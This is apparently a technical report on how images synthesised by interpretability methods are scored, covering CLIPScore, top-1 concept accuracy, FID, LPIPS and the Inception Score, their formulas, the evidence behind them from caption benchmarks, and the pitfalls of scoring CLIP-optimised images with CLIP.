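# Scoring images synthesised by interpretability methods: CLIPScore, top-1 concept accuracy and their limits

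## How a network's concept becomes an image, and how the image is scored

A vision network is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image as input. Many vision networks are classifiers, which output a number for every class on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of the photograph collection ImageNet. The class with the highest number is the classifier's answer. Training sets millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what makes the network answer "tiger". Interpretability researchers try to find out, and some of their methods build an image from scratch that should show what the network, or one part of it, has learned about a concept.

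Researchers need to score these images, if only to compare methods, and two common measures are CLIPScore and top-1 concept accuracy. CLIPScore uses a separate model, CLIP, to measure how well an image matches the concept's name. Top-1 concept accuracy is the share of images for which a classifier's first choice is the intended concept. Researchers often report measures of realism as well. Most of these scores come from captioning and image generation. In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) name CLIPScore and a realism measure called FID as typical measures for generated images, and warn that using outside models as judges may introduce those models' own biases. Image generation aims to produce a good image, whereas interpretability uses the image as evidence about the network. A high score alone does not show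 whether the image carries information about the network or only has recognisable content.

In this report, the target model is the network under study, and the target concept is the class, word or internal feature that the image should show. The judge is the person or model that scores the image. Sometimes the target model is also the judge.

### From noise to a picture

In ordinary training the images stay fixed and the weights change. Inversion reverses this: the weights stay fixed, and a program searches for an input image that makes the target model produce a chosen output or internal state. The search usually starts from random noise. The program runs the noise through the target model, reads off the chosen output (say, the number for "tiger") and computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel how much that output would grow if the pixel became slightly brighter. Then it shifts every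 pixel a little in the direction that raises the output, and repeats the whole step, often hundreds or thousands of times. With $x$ for the image, $a(x)$ for the chosen output and $\eta$ for the step size, one step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \,\nabla_x \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Feature visualisation uses this procedure to produce a picture. The output $a(x)$ may belong to a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply one filter at every position in the image), a direction (a weighted mixture of neurons) or a class. Other inversions try to reproduce a whole internal state recorded from one photograph, and $a(x)$ is then the negative distance between the recorded state and the state that $x$ produces. Researchers can score these inversions by comparing the result with the original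 photograph, but they have no such original for a class such as "tiger".

Without the penalty, the resulting image is often unrecognisable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a great many settings of those numbers increase the tiger output, most of which look nothing like a tiger. Gradient steps tend to produce fine, high-frequency patterns that a person sees as coloured static but the network may still classify with near certainty. The search therefore needs an image prior, which is anything outside the target model that pushes it towards natural-looking images. Priors differ greatly in how much information about natural images they add.

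The weakest ones only encourage smoothness. Total variation, a common choice, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises static heavily and smooth areas lightly. Random shifts and small rotations between steps have a similar effect, because they disrupt patterns that work only at one exact position. Neither method contains any information about tigers or other animals.

Statistics of real images are a stronger prior. Many networks store the mean and variance of each channel's activity over their training photographs, and the program can penalise an image whose means and variances differ from the stored values. It can also push the image towards the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. Averages over all classes contain little information about any one class, but averages over tiger photographs alone would introduce some of what the image is supposed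 to reveal.

The strongest prior is a generator, a network $G$ already trained to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. The search then varies $z$ instead of the pixels to maximise $a(G(z))$. Nearly everything $G$ can produce looks like a photograph, so people recognise the results far more easily. Some generators produce a plausible picture for any target.

### CLIP and the semantic scores

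Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, raising the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each true pair and lowering it for mismatched combinations. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A photograph of a tiger and the words "a photo of a tiger" should therefore have similar embeddings. Because the text can be anything, CLIP can compare an image with a concept even if nobody has collected labelled photographs of it, which makes it attractive for scoring synthesised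 images.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned that comparison into a score. They designed it for photo captions and validated it there. With $v$ for the embedding of the image and $c$ for the embedding of the text,

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max\big(\cos(c, v),\, 0\big)$$

The formula allows values from 0 to 2.5. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and theirs generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to roughly 0 to 1. The score for a set of images is the average. Hessel and colleagues' standard set-up puts "A photo depicts" in front of the text and uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. A different version or prefix can shift the scores, so comparing CLIPScores across papers is risky. Some papers also seem to report the bare cosine under nearly the same name. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance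 with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) reports CLIP scores of about 0.36 for a text-to-image model. These look like bare cosines, and the rescaled value would be about 0.9.

Top-1 concept accuracy throws away the size of the match and keeps only the winner. For $N$ images $x_i$ with target concepts $c_i$, and a judge that gives class $k$ the value $J_k(x)$,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k J_k(x_i) = c_i\Big]$$

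The bracket counts 1 if the judge's first choice is the target concept and 0 otherwise. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, and blind guessing among $K$ equally frequent classes gives $1/K$. The judge may be the target model, a second classifier or CLIP. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) calls accuracy a coarse measure because it ignores where things are in the image and whether parts of them are wrong. For example, a tiger's head with three bodies counts as much as a whole tiger.

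CLIP zero-shot accuracy is the same formula with CLIP as the judge. CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so the researcher writes one, and $J_k(x)$ is the cosine between the image and the $k$-th name. Radford and colleagues also convert the cosines into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s \cos(v, t_k)\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(s \cos(v, t_j)\big)}$$

Here $t_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th name, and $s$ is a scale learned during CLIP's training. It starts at 1/0.07, about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. The scale affects how spread out the probabilities are, but not which name has the highest probability.

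The wording of the labels affects which one scores highest. ImageNet has one class for the crane on a building site and another for the bird, and a text encoder that receives only the word "crane" cannot distinguish them. "Boxer" is a dog breed in one pet dataset but an athlete almost anywhere else. Radford and colleagues found that writing "A photo of a" before each name improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. A difference of a few points between two interpretability methods can therefore be smaller than the effect of label wording.

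CLIP also misclassifies ordinary photographs. Its best model chose the right class for 76.2% of ImageNet images, and it was quite weak on satellite images, German traffic signs and counting. A synthesised image of a traffic sign may therefore score badly because CLIP misclassifies it. Internal features are harder to score. A channel that responds to curves of a certain tilt has no obvious name, and someone has to supply one before either semantic score can be computed.

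### Scores of realism and likeness

The Inception Score is the oldest of the common realism measures. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for human raters of generated images. It uses Inception, a classifier with ImageNet's classes:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

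Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probabilities for one image, $p(y)$ is their average over the whole set, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first differs from the second. The score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images spread over many classes. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) gives its range as 1 to the number of classes. Salimans and colleagues reported that the score correlated very well with human judgement, and advised computing it on a large set of about 50,000 images.

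Feature visualisations can get close to the maximum Inception Score however odd they look. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) showed that a set with no more images than classes gets the highest possible score if the classifier assigns each image to a different class with certainty. A method that synthesises one image per class is designed to produce such a set, and it can come close if Inception classifies the images as the target model does. The score doesn't compare the images with real ones, which was Heusel and colleagues' objection to it.

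Their alternative was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It runs a set of real images and a set of synthesised ones through Inception-v3, takes the activations at the last pooling layer, and summarises each set by its mean and its covariance (how the activations vary together):

$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

The synthesised set has mean $m$ and covariance $C$; the real set has $m_w$ and $C_w$. For a single activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, and it works in roughly the same way for many activations. FID is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and it has no upper limit. Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in ImageNet pictures. FID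 rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell.

FID is computed over a set of images, so it cannot score a single image. Tavakolian and colleagues point out that it is also sensitive to the size of the set. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each measurement, while a method that makes one image for each of 1,000 classes produces only 1,000. Comparing FIDs from two interpretability papers is therefore unreliable when each used so few images.

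LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two individual images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements on small image patches. In the main task people saw a patch and two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original, in about three seconds on average. Distances between the internal activations of trained networks matched these choices better than the classical formulas did, and the judgements served to tune the weight of each channel. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the distance as

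$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat F^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat F^{\,l}_{0hw}\big) \big\|_2^2$$

For each layer $l$, of height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, the formula subtracts one image's normalised activations from the other's at every position, multiplies each channel's difference by its learned weight in $w_l$, squares the results and averages over positions. Identical images score 0, and less similar images score higher. Zhang and colleagues chose patches of only 64 by 64 pixels partly to keep high-level meaning out of the judgements, so LPIPS measures visual similarity by design.

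LPIPS compares two images, so it suits inversions of a particular photograph, where a lower value is better. The concept "tiger" has no correct image to compare against. Researchers also use LPIPS to compare outputs with each other. Chen and colleagues computed it between images from the same prompt and counted a higher value as better, because it meant more variety.

| Score | What it compares | Range | Better |
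|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | one image with one text | 0 to 2.5, in practice about 0 to 1 | higher |
| Top-1 concept accuracy | a classifier's first choice with the target concept | 0 to 1 | higher |
| CLIP zero-shot accuracy | CLIP's first choice from a written list with the target concept | 0 to 1 | higher |
| FID | a set of images with a set of real images | 0 upwards | lower |
| LPIPS | one image with another image | 0 upwards | lower, if the second image is a reference |
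| Inception Score | class probabilities for each image with their average over the set | 1 to the number of classes | higher |

The six scores differ in whether they depend on the intended concept. Shuffling the labels without changing the images, so that the tiger counts as an attempt at "teapot", lowers CLIPScore and both accuracies. FID, LPIPS and the Inception Score stay the same because their formulas don't use the labels. CLIPScore and the accuracies are semantic scores, which measure whether the image shows the concept. FID and LPIPS are perceptual scores, which measure whether it looks real or resembles a reference. The Inception Score fits neither group well. It uses a classifier but ignores the intended concept, and researchers mostly use it as a stand-in for realism, so it goes with the perceptual scores.

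The two groups of metrics can move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues varied how strongly a text-to-image model is pushed towards its prompt. When they raised a constant strength from 5 to 9, the CLIP score improved from 0.3570 to 0.3616, but FID worsened from 24.04 to 26.07. The changes are small, but 9 is the better setting by CLIP score and 5 is the better setting by FID.

### Two tigers

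Semantic scores can also disagree with each other. In a hypothetical example, two images are both attempts at the ImageNet class "tiger", and the written list of names contains only "tiger" and "tiger cat" (a striped domestic cat, also an ImageNet class).

| | Cosine with "tiger" | Cosine with "tiger cat" | CLIPScore for "tiger" | CLIP's first choice | Probability of "tiger" at scale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
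| Image A | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.725 | tiger cat | 0.27 |
| Image B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.55 | tiger | 0.95 |

CLIPScore uses only the cosine with "tiger", so image A scores clearly higher, with $2.5 \times 0.29 = 0.725$ against $2.5 \times 0.22 = 0.55$ for image B. CLIP zero-shot accuracy also depends on the cosine with the rival name, "tiger cat". Image A is marginally closer to "tiger cat" than to "tiger", so it counts as a miss. Image B matches both names less well than A does, but it counts as a hit because it is closer to "tiger".

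The probabilities depend on the gaps between the cosines, multiplied by the scale. At a scale of 100, A's gap of 0.01 in favour of "tiger cat" becomes 1, so the probability of "tiger" is $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. B's gap of 0.03 in favour of "tiger" becomes 3, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.95$. At the scale of about 14 with which CLIP's training began, the same cosines would give 0.46 and 0.61. The winning labels would stay the same, but B's classification would look much less certain.

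Both scores are correct. A might be a clear picture of some striped cat, while B might be a murky picture with an unmistakable tiger's face. If "teapot" replaced "tiger cat" on the list, A would presumably pass too. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list, and a CLIPScore doesn't show how well the image matches similar concepts.

### The stock photograph

An image can score well without containing any information about the target model. If someone submitted a stock photograph of a tiger as the output of an interpretability method, its CLIPScore would be high and any competent classifier would rank "tiger" first. A large set of such photographs would also get an excellent FID, provided that the reference set consisted of tiger photographs.

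This works because, in the formulas, a semantic score depends only on the image, the label and the judge. The target model can affect the score only through the image, and we cannot tell from the score whether it did. Realism measures do not fix this problem, because a real photograph would get the best possible score on them.

Using the target model as the judge makes the score depend on that model, but the stock photograph still passes if the model classifies tigers correctly. The coloured static from an inversion without a prior also passes, because the search optimised the same output that is used for grading. This static is a false positive, meaning that the judge accepts it although it does not show what it is supposed to. An accuracy near 100% would mean only that the search succeeded.

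The stock-photograph argument has a good reply, at least for methods that start from noise and supply no outside knowledge of the concept. If such a method produces an image with a tiger's stripes, whiskers and face, those features must have come from the target model's weights, because neither the noise nor a smoothness penalty contains them. On this view, a high score from an independent judge is evidence about the target model, because the score confirms that the image has recognisable content and the method's design accounts for where that content came from.

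The reply is sound, but only when its condition holds. It holds with a smoothness penalty. Stored channel averages are a borderline case. They are part of the target model and describe photographs in general, so they may help an image look natural but can hardly supply a tiger's face. The condition fails with a generator trained on images of tigers, because the target model then only has to select among tigers the generator can already produce, and a rather crude signal may be enough for that. It also fails if the search uses CLIP to improve the image, since CLIP's knowledge of tigers then shapes the image directly. The researcher can also introduce outside knowledge. Someone who tries fifty settings of $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the best-looking tigers has used their own idea of a tiger, even though no formula includes it.

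Even where the condition holds, the reply shows only that the target model's weights contain enough to draw a recognisable tiger. For interpretability, an image is informative if it lets someone predict or explain the target model's behaviour better than the concept's name alone would. Stripes in the image don't meet this standard, because anyone who knows that the output is labelled "tiger" already expects them.

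Making an image more recognisable can make it less faithful to the network. For example, a classifier might identify tigers only by the texture of their fur. An accurate visualisation of its tiger output would show orange and black stripes with no animal, and CLIP might match that image to "rug" rather than "tiger". A strong image prior would add a head and four paws, which would raise the scores but hide the classifier's reliance on texture. A semantic score, whether low or high, therefore doesn't prove whether an image is informative about the network.

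For any method that reports these scores, then, there are three things to ask.

1. Who judges the image? A judge that took part in the search, or that closely resembles a model that did, may accept static. An independent judge has blind spots and depends on the wording of the labels.
2. Where could the recognisable content have come from? The candidates are the target model, the image prior, the judge itself if the search used it, and the researcher's choice of settings.
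3. Did anyone check the image against the target model's behaviour? A check of this kind makes a prediction that could fail, for example about which new photographs will strongly activate the channel in the picture, and compares it with what people can predict from the name alone.

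## CLIPScore as tested on photo captions

The evidence that CLIPScore agrees with human judgements comes from photo captions. Hessel and colleagues mainly tested whether the score ranked captions across many photographs as people did, and whether it was higher for the better of two captions for the same photograph. None of the images came from an interpretability method. The results are strong, but they support some uses of the score much better than others.

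The tests used the standard set-up of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, the prefix "A photo depicts" and a weight of 2.5. Hessel and colleagues recommend the prefix because it slightly improved agreement with human ratings. The weight only makes the numbers easier to read and doesn't change any ranking, so none of the results below depend on it. It suits only ViT-B/32, since another version of CLIP could have a different spread of cosines.

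### Agreement with human raters

The main test used Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 5,664 pairs of a photograph and a caption. Each pair has three expert ratings from 1 (the caption is unrelated to the image) to 4 (it has no errors). Hessel and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which in its simplest form is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rated items, $C$ counts the pairs that the score and the raters rank in the same order, and $D$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. A four-point scale produces many ties, so Hessel and colleagues used a variant that adjusts for them, and they multiplied the result by 100.

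CLIPScore reached 51.2. Without ties, this would mean that the score and the raters order roughly three pairs in four the same way. SPICE, an older metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human-written reference captions, reached 44.9. CLIPScore's result is impressive because it used no references, while SPICE had four or five for each photograph. The best rival, ViLBERTScore-F, reached 50.1.

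These correlations also depend on how researchers handle the ratings. When Hessel and colleagues averaged the three ratings for each image-caption pair instead of treating them separately, SPICE's correlation rose from 44.9 to 52.9. Correlations from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Two further tests are easier to interpret because each item offers two captions for one photograph, so guessing scores 50%. FOIL takes a correct caption and swaps one noun for a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". Pascal-50S has 4,000 pairs of captions, each with 48 human judgements, and the majority's choice counts as correct.

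| Test | The two captions | CLIPScore higher for the correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal-50S | both by people, one of them wrong | 99.3% |
| Pascal-50S | one by a person, one by a machine | 96.4% |
| FOIL | identical except for one wrong noun | 87.2% |
| Pascal-50S | both by machines | 70.4% |
| Pascal-50S | both by people, both correct | 56.5% |

CLIPScore was very good at rejecting mismatched captions but weak at ranking two acceptable ones. The last row needs a caveat because the Pascal-50S raters never saw the photographs. They compared two candidate captions with a reference caption, so the majority's choice partly reflects which candidate resembled the reference, which CLIPScore does not use. Metrics that did use references scored at most 65.4% on the same pairs. The 56.5% is therefore weak evidence that CLIPScore cannot rank two good captions, and no evidence that CLIPScore can.

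In a smaller test, the raters did look at the images. Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, partly to check that CLIP had not memorised its test images. The researchers themselves chose the better of two machine captions for each photograph. CLIPScore matched their majority choice in 86% of cases, against 93% agreement among the raters. Always picking the shorter caption would have scored 72%, only 14 percentage points below CLIPScore.

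If the pattern carries over to synthesised images, a high CLIPScore is decent evidence that an image labelled "tiger" doesn't show a teapot, but poor evidence that one recognisable tiger is better than another. A paper that uses average CLIPScore to rank two interpretability methods, when both produce recognisable images, relies on the score's ability to make this finer distinction, which has the least evidence behind it.

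Averaging over many images might help, since errors on single images can cancel. The closest test of this compared 12 captioning systems by their average scores. Those averages had rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 with two human measures of quality, but Hessel and colleagues considered 12 systems too few for fine comparisons.

### One label, many images

Choosing between two captions for one photograph keeps the image fixed, whereas inversion keeps the label fixed, often at one or two words, and varies the image. The formula is the same, but evidence from the first task does not automatically apply to the second. Blur, colours and style are constant when two captions are scored against one photograph, but they differ between synthesised images and can affect the cosine. The Flickr8K-Expert correlation did compare scores across images, but these were all ordinary photographs, with many different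 captions. With "A photo depicts" in front of the label, an image might score higher simply by looking more like a photograph.

*EvalGIM* (2024), which describes a software library for evaluating image generators, notes that CLIPScore may favour stereotypical images. Such a bias would lower the score of an image that accurately shows a network's unusual version of a concept.

Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on one kind of unnatural image, clip-art scenes of two cartoon children. It did worse than the metrics that use reference captions, but it beat two baselines by a wide margin. One baseline always chose the longer caption, the other paired the captions with shuffled images, and both reached 53%. CLIP can evidently match text to pictures that are not photographs, although here too the captions varied and each image stayed fixed.

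Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) come closest to a test in the right direction in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*. They collected about 2,800 images, 95% of them made by text-to-image models, for 165 prompts, and ordered the images for each prompt by number of errors. If the prompt asks for a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear, an image without the bear has one error. A good score should fall as the number of errors rises.

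Saxon and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation on which 100 is a perfect ordering. CLIPScore reached 71.4. The best judge they tested, which has GPT-4V (a model that takes both images and text) answer questions about each image, reached 79.6. On a second measure, of how cleanly the scores separate groups of images with different errors, CLIPScore reached 90.7 and the GPT-4V judge 84.2. The GPT-4V judge needed about a million times as much computation, and Saxon and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore is sufficient or even preferable.

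The ordering result deserves more weight than the separation result. Separation is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups' scores, and it ignores which group scored higher. It also tends to be high when the groups are small, and these groups averaged 3.4 images. With three images in each group, random scores without ties would give an average separation of about 57 out of 100. Judges that count correct answers produce many ties, which lowers their separation. Ties distort the ordering measure in the opposite direction. Saxon and colleagues point out that this measure penalises continuous scores such as CLIPScore, so the true gap in ordering may be smaller than eight points.

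CLIPScore did not seem to do worse on images just because they were synthetic. Its ordering score was 58.0 on real photographs and 69.3 on the errors that text-to-image models made on their own, though the kinds of error differed between the sets. But the synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, whose output looks much like ordinary pictures. Neither study included inversions made with only a smoothness penalty, which look far stranger.

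### Blind spots on ordinary images

CLIPScore's accuracy drops sharply when the wrong caption is nearly right. Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, collected a vision-language model's wrong answers to questions about photographs. They turned each wrong answer and the matching human answer into sentences that differed only in a detail, such as the colour of the grass.

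Over 38,383 such pairs, CLIPScore failed to put the correct sentence first in 46.34% of cases, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. People failed in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000. Some of the failures are probably noise in the data, because an expert who checked 100 of the supposedly wrong answers found that about a tenth were right. That is far too little noise to explain the gap between CLIPScore and people.

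In Ahmadi and Agrawal's tests, naming something visible in the picture raised a caption's score even if the sentence made no sense. For a photograph of a giraffe on brown grass, "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405 and "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736. These are not ordinary CLIPScores, because Ahmadi and Agrawal rescaled the scores within each experiment. Across 23,841 sets of captions, nonsense sentences that named an object in the picture averaged 0.526, while true sentences averaged 0.501.

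**Word order and attribute binding.** Ahmadi and Agrawal also shuffled the words of 214,354 correct sentences, and CLIPScore failed to rank the original above the shuffled version in 34.32% of cases. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced the ARO benchmark, which tests word order and attribute binding (matching each attribute to the right object). For instance, a model has to distinguish a black cat beside a white dog from a white cat beside a black dog. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) explains that the attribute task offers two captions and the order tasks offer five, so guessing gives 50% and 20% respectively.

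*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32, the version behind the standard CLIPScore, scored 63.2% on ARO's attribute task and 59.4% and 47.3% on its two order tasks. But a captioning model given no image scored nearly 99% on the order tasks based only on how natural each sentence was, so high scores on ARO are weak evidence of visual ability. CLIP's low scores still count against it, since it did poorly even where the wording alone was enough to identify the correct caption.

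This weakness hardly matters for ImageNet classes with short names, because a label such as "tiger" has no word order to scramble. It matters more for internal features, which often take a phrase to describe. If a channel responds to a dark centre with a bright edge, CLIPScore may be nearly as high for an image with a bright centre and a dark edge. These experiments rearranged only captions, so they don't show whether CLIPScore falls when a tiger's parts are in the wrong places.

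There is less evidence on how CLIPScore handles written words in images. Ahmadi and Agrawal open with a photograph of a book and two captions that differ only in the title they give, as a case where CLIPScore cannot distinguish the wrong caption from the right one. In their breakdown by question type, sentences about brands, which often require reading a logo, averaged 0.458 when correct and 0.440 when incorrect, compared with 0.544 and 0.436 for sentences about animals.

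CLIPScore seems to be a poor check on the wording of text in an image. For synthesised images, the more serious risk is that text raises the score too much. CLIP learned from web images, some of which contain the words of their own captions, so an image that spelled out "tiger" might match the label without showing an animal. The caption tests don't cover this case.

**Fine-grained categories.** ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and an image of the wrong breed should be marked as incorrect. In the same breakdown, the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect sentences was 0.108 for questions about which animal the photograph shows, but only 0.052 for questions about a type or kind. This suggests that the score becomes less reliable as categories get narrower. The comparison is rough, because the correct and incorrect sentences came from different questions,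 and a gap between averages does not show how often the wrong kind scores higher.

Object size also affects the score. Ahmadi and Agrawal picked one large and one small object from each of 24,610 photographs and wrote a sentence of the form "There is a pizza" for each object. Both sentences were true, but the sentences about large objects scored higher on average (0.434 versus 0.396). A synthesised image in which a tiger fills the frame may therefore outscore one with a small tiger in tall grass, even if the target model relies on the grass.

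### Variants and rivals in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report CLIPScore. *Semantic-First*, an October 2026 paper on generating images with a chosen emotional tone, reports it alongside a question-answering score. The paper multiplies the cosine by 100 instead of 2.5.

The simplest way to improve CLIPScore is to use a larger CLIP model. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (Gomes, Zerva and Martins, 2025) compared 19 CLIP models on human ratings. On Flickr8K-Expert, the correlation rose from 51.5 with ViT-B/32 to 56.6 with an Apple model trained on 5 billion image–text pairs. Size helped less with CLIP's blind spots. On VALSE, which alters one linguistic detail in a caption, such as a number or a spatial relation, the original CLIP had scored 64.0%, against 50% for guessing. A large multilingual model scored 67.6%, and extra training on human ratings and multilingual captions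 raised that to 69.7%.

The same three researchers also built a word-level variant, described in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025). The variant hides random words of the caption and random patches of the image and recomputes CLIPScore each time. If hiding a word raises the score, that word is probably wrong. The spread of the scores also gives an estimate of uncertainty, which a single CLIPScore does not provide.

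When a FOIL caption contained a wrong noun, the method identified it 51.4% of the time with a large CLIP model, whereas an existing gradient-based method did so 83.6% of the time. Hiding words is little use for short labels, because a label such as "tiger" has nothing left to compare once its only word is hidden. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that one-word captions don't yield meaningful uncertainty estimates, although hiding patches of the image still works.

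Region-level scoring suits synthesised images better. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) scores each patch of the image separately. For the attribute "eyeglasses", it compares a patch with "This is a photo of eyeglasses" and "This is a photo without eyeglasses" and turns the two similarities into a probability. The image's score is a weighted sum over patches, with the most weight given to those that best match the first sentence.

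Lu and colleagues tested how well the scores separate images with an attribute from images without it, measured as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For small, local attributes, the distance grew from 1.47 with CLIPScore to 2.03 with their method. For attributes of the whole image, it grew from 0.83 to 1.13. Accuracy in classifying faces by attribute rose only from 79.44% to 79.75%. They list composition, counting and negation as remaining weaknesses, because the method still relies on CLIP to match images with text. For a synthesised tiger, the patch scores could still indicate whether the match comes from a face or from stripes all over the image, which a single cosine similarity cannot do.

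Question-answering judges replace the cosine similarity. TIFA and DSG use a language model to turn the prompt into questions, and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that fit the prompt. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows what the text describes, and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. These judges can show which requirement an image failed. But a one-word label such as "tiger" has little to break down, so TIFA or DSG may produce only the question of whether the image shows a tiger.

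The two families also measure different things. *What makes a good metric?* (2024) found moderate to strong correlations among the question-answering metrics but no strong correlation between them and CLIPScore. When the two disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is right. Question-answering scores depend heavily on the model that answers the questions. In Saxon and colleagues' ordering test, DSG scored 79.6 with GPT-4V and 29.5 with Fuyu, a weaker model.

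*CapProbe* (2026), which evaluates detailed captions, lists problems with asking a language model directly for a score: scores that change from run to run, high costs, and circularity when similar models wrote the reference captions. It favours having the model answer multiple-choice questions with checkable answers. A person can supply those answers for a photograph by looking at it, but for a feature visualisation they would first have to know what the feature responds to.

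## Images optimised against CLIP and then scored by CLIP

The caption tests used photographs, cartoons and the output of image generators, none of which were made to raise CLIP's score. Researchers who study CLIP itself optimise images to match a prompt according to CLIP, and some then use CLIP to score the match. The model used to optimise the image and the model that scores it are then the same network or closely related ones, so agreement with human raters on ordinary photographs is no longer a reason to trust the score.

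### From a prompt to an image

CLIP has no output labelled "tiger", so the inversion takes its target from the text encoder. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, embedded the prompt once and then changed an image, starting from random noise, so that its embedding moved towards the prompt's. Their search solves

$$\max_x \; \cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big) - \alpha\,\text{TV}(x) - \beta\,\|x\|_1$$

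where $V$ is CLIP's image encoder, $T$ its text encoder and $p$ the prompt. TV is total variation, the smoothness penalty, and the last term penalises large pixel values.

$A$ is an augmentation, a random change made to the image before CLIP processes it. Kazemi and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled the image, varied its colours and sometimes added noise. At each step the program makes several altered copies and raises the cosine for all of them together. The search takes 3,400 steps, starting at 64 by 64 pixels and increasing to 128 and then 224.

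Like the smoothness penalty, these augmentations are weak priors, so if a prompt about a panda produces a recognisable panda, the information about what pandas look like came from CLIP's weights.

### The objective is nearly the score

Since CLIPScore is a rescaled cosine, its gradient for any positive cosine is

$$\nabla_x\, \text{CLIPScore}(x, p) = 2.5\, \nabla_x \cos\big(V(x),\, T(p)\big)$$

so any small change to the image that raises one raises the other. The search and the score do differ in some details: the search averages over altered copies and pays a penalty for rough images, and the standard score adds its prefix to the text. But these details bring in no outside evidence about what the image shows. If the same CLIP does both jobs, a high CLIPScore shows that the optimisation worked, much as a low training error shows that a network has fitted its training data.

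CLIP zero-shot accuracy is only slightly more reliable than CLIPScore for images optimised against CLIP. Optimising an image to raise its cosine with "tiger" gives that name a large advantage over the others. CLIP can still match the image more closely to "tiger cat", because the optimisation doesn't directly lower that cosine. An image can score highly on either measure and still be unrecognisable to people.

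### What the images revealed

Kazemi and colleagues examined what their images contained, partly by eye and partly with classifiers, and did not report a CLIPScore. Most of their inversions used the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

Visual inspection of the inverted images showed that CLIP can blend concepts that rarely occur together, such as a panda dressed as a mad scientist and mixing chemicals. It also revealed errors, such as a big kitten chasing a small dog for the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten". This fits CLIP's trouble with word order and attributes in captions, which other researchers measured without inversion. CLIPScore would probably miss the error because it relies on CLIP and so shares the weakness that produced it.

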